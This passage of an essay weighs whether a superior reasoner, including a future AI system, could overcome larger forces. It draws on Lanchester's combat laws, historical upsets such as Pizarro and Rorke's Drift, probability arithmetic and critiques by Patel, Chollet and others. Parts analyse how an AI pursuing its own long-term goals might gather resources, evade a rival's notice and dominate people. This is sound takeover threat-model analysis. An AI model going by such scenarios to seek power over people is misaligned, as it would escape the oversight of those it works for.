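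Numbers count twice because a larger force fires more shots and must also lose more people before its fire slackens. This requires that everyone can aim at any enemy and switch targets at once. The model also assumes that the fighters within each side are identical and that neither side reinforces or retreats. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) explains that the linear law instead suits a series of one-on-one duels, as in ancient warfare. Under that law, a side facing three times its numbers needs only three times the effectiveness.

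The square law fits real battles poorly. Researchers have applied Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, Kursk, the Ardennes and the current war in Ukraine. According to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025), chance events make simulations of particular battles diverge from what happened. In J. H. Engel's well-known 1954 analysis of Iwo Jima, the model matched American strength day by day, but Engel had no daily figures for the Japanese, so he could test only half of the model.

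Under this law, planning can still make up for smaller numbers. Suppose the 100 blue fighters can fight the 300 red ones in three separate groups of 100, one after another. Red's strength is then r(100² + 100² + 100²) instead of r × 300², so blue fighters need to be three times as effective as red ones to draw, instead of nine times. If blue can split red into nine equal groups, its fighters only need to be as effective as red's.

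Lanchester's own example was Nelson's plan for the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, which assumed 40 British ships against 46 French and Spanish ones. In a single fight between equal ships, the British would lose everything and the enemy would have about 23 ships left. Nelson meant to cut the enemy line and concentrate on part of it. If 32 British ships fight 23 while the other 8 hold off the remaining 23, the strengths become

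32² + 8² = 1,088 and 23² + 23² = 1,058

and the British have a slight advantage. In the actual battle, 27 British ships fought 33 and lost none. A slight advantage can't explain that result. Much of the difference came from faster gunnery and better-trained crews, which a plan can use but can't create on the day.

### Small forces that beat large ones

History has many upsets that look like victories of intelligence over numbers, including the Spanish conquests that Yudkowsky and Soares mention. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro's 168 men seized the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca from among thousands of his followers. Pizarro had steel weapons, horses and a few guns. He also had a plan that Atahualpa apparently did not anticipate, since most of his attendants came unarmed. But the empire had just been through a civil war, after an epidemic that probably killed the previous ruler.

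The Spanish conquest of Mexico offers a rough comparison because Hernán Cortés fought for Tenochtitlan twice. In June 1520, the Aztecs drove him out of the city and killed hundreds of his men, which shows that Spanish horses and steel were not enough on their own. He took the city in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed many of its people. Winning those allies took diplomatic skill, but it worked because the Aztecs already had many enemies, and nobody had planned the smallpox epidemic.

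Two battles on 22 January 1879 separate the effect of technology from the effect of how it is used even more clearly. At Isandlwana, about 20,000 Zulus overran some 1,800 British and colonial troops and killed more than 1,300. At nearby Rorke's Drift, about 150 defenders with the same type of rifle as the troops at Isandlwana held off between 3,000 and 4,000 Zulus. By the square law, each defender would have needed to be some 500 times as effective as each attacker. The defenders succeeded by building walls of grain bags and biscuit boxes, which limited how many Zulus could reach them at once and made the fight more like a series of duels.

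Winning a battle doesn't guarantee winning the war. At Cannae in 216 BC, Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a Roman army much larger than his own. But Rome kept raising new armies and won the war 15 years later.

People remember upsets, so a list of them exaggerates how often they happen. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft counted wars between very unequal sides from 1800 to 1998 and found that the stronger side won about 70 per cent. But the weaker side won about 63 per cent of the wars in which it fought differently from its enemy, for example by answering a conventional attack with guerrilla warfare. Strategy may not fully explain these wins, because guerrillas also tend to have mountains or jungle to hide in, and a strong country may give up a distant war that matters little to it.

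### A small advantage, many times over

Repetition favours the better strategist, as it does in chess matches and the bluffing game. If a strategist has a 55 per cent chance of winning each of 101 independent encounters, the chance of winning at least 51 is

Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.84

where the sum runs from k = 51 to 101 and C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k encounters are the wins.

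| Independent encounters | Chance of winning most of them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 11 | 63% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Repetition can also overcome a shortage of resources. Suppose two players bet one coin at a time until one of them has everything. A player who starts with a coins out of N, and wins each bet with probability p, takes the lot with probability

(1 − (q/p)ᵃ) / (1 − (q/p)ᴺ)

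where q is 1 − p. With p at 0.55, a player with 10 coins against 30 wins about 87 per cent of the time. An equally skilled player would win 25 per cent. But if the 10-coin player has to stake everything on each bet, two wins in a row are necessary, and the chance falls to 30 per cent. A player who starts with 1 coin against 39 usually goes broke early and wins only 18 per cent of the time, even with small bets.

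A single war gives little of this benefit. It contains many battles, but they share one army, one set of allies and often one plan, so a wrong belief about the enemy can do damage in all of them. A lost battle also makes the next one harder. An election has millions of voters, but the same recession or scandal affects them all. A company that negotiates thousands of separate contracts fits the arithmetic above much better, so a machine's slight advantage would probably show there sooner than in a war.

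### Intelligence is not the same as power

Some critics doubt that people rise to power through better reasoning. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many areas, as it is commonly defined, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. If it instead means skill with abstract ideas, he argues, then the most intelligent people, such as physicists, are not the most powerful.

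Patel argues that power comes mostly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. An American president is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the government as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they reward strategic reasoning by design. The warning is fair, because most of the evidence on machine strategists comes from games.

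One weakness of the comparison among people is that they differ from each other in intelligence far less than they might differ from a future machine. Height predicts little about success among professional basketball players because nearly all of them are tall, but they would still beat a team of small children. One of Patel's readers made a related point by asking whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence can be important even if other qualities also matter a great deal.

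Patel thinks intelligence matters more for groups than for individuals. Richard Trevithick, who developed the high-pressure steam engine, died poor, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else, rather than one AI system to outthink everyone. If he is right, AI systems could come to dominate business even if none of them is a brilliant strategist.

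The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and culture, according to the summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. He thinks that the environment currently limits human intelligence more than the brain does, and that most human intelligence is stored in civilisation. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence from "techne", the ability to solve problems with technology and other means. For example, a brilliant general in the Stone Age could not have planned an air campaign, because aircraft did not exist.

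But AI systems don't start in the Stone Age, because they learn from much of what civilisation has written down and their owners can connect them to its tools. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, also argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that knowledge opens up plans which others can't foresee. It observed that the civilisation of 2017 would seem magical to people from 1517. They wouldn't recognise the design of an air conditioner as a way to cool a house, because they wouldn't know how pressure affects temperature.

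Pizarro's ambush was a plan of this unexpected kind. The possibility of such plans is a reason to expect more from a better reasoner than calculations based on known options suggest. But that reason is hard to weigh because nobody can count the options people have missed. Also, most of the air conditioner's advantage comes from five centuries of experiments, and a machine couldn't learn everything they revealed by thinking harder.

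### Waiting for experiments and factories

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, lists several obstacles that limit the returns to extra intelligence in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. These include the slow experiments that Kelly mentions, the limits of prediction and physics, construction time, missing data, and laws and habits that slow people down. Amodei expects a more intelligent system to find ways around many of them over time. He guesses that AI could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years.

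Ord shows how much such delays matter when AI systems build better AI systems. He calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some fixed length, progress can still be very fast, but it can't become infinite in a finite time, however large each improvement is.

The same reasoning applies to a strategist who gathers resources. A machine with a thousandth of its rival's wealth needs about ten doublings to catch up, or ten years at one doubling a year, if the rival's wealth stays constant. A better reasoner might double its wealth every three months, through better investments or by persuading people to help, and catch up in two and a half years. It would still have to survive until then, and the rival might notice. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* avoids this problem by counting an agent as "strategically superhuman"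 only once it has the resources to act.

Faster thinking can shorten an operation only by the time spent planning, because troops still move at the same speed. If a staff spends nine months planning and three months moving troops, a machine that plans instantly cuts the operation from twelve months to three. If planning takes three months and movement takes nine, the same machine cuts it only to nine.

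### Opponents who have AI too

Kaufman's prize rules ban computer help. With a good engine and an extra knight, even a weak player would win nearly every game against Leela, because traps meant for people don't work on engines. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a similar argument about AI in general in their 2022 essay *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They distinguish AI systems that pursue long-term goals of their own from systems that do shorter, well-defined tasks for people. They think extra reasoning helps less as plans get longer, because the future becomes too uncertain. If so, human leaders with good AI tools for short-term tasks could keep up with an AI system that pursues its own long-term goals.

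The superforecasters' results count somewhat against the essay's argument, since better reasoning let them predict months further ahead than other people could. The argument is stronger for plans that span decades, where no forecaster has a good record. It also depends on people being able to use their tools quickly enough. In chess, people eventually stopped improving on their engines' play, and in an attack that unfolds in minutes, a human leader could do little except approve the machine's advice.

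An AI system could also run thousands of copies of itself, which would share information faster than people can in meetings. The copies would be less likely to compete with each other than the ambitious members of a human government. But they would also share weaknesses. If they all misjudged the same situation, as copies of KataGo misjudged the ring attack, the arithmetic of independent encounters would no longer apply. Each copy also needs chips and electricity, so the side with more money can run more of them.
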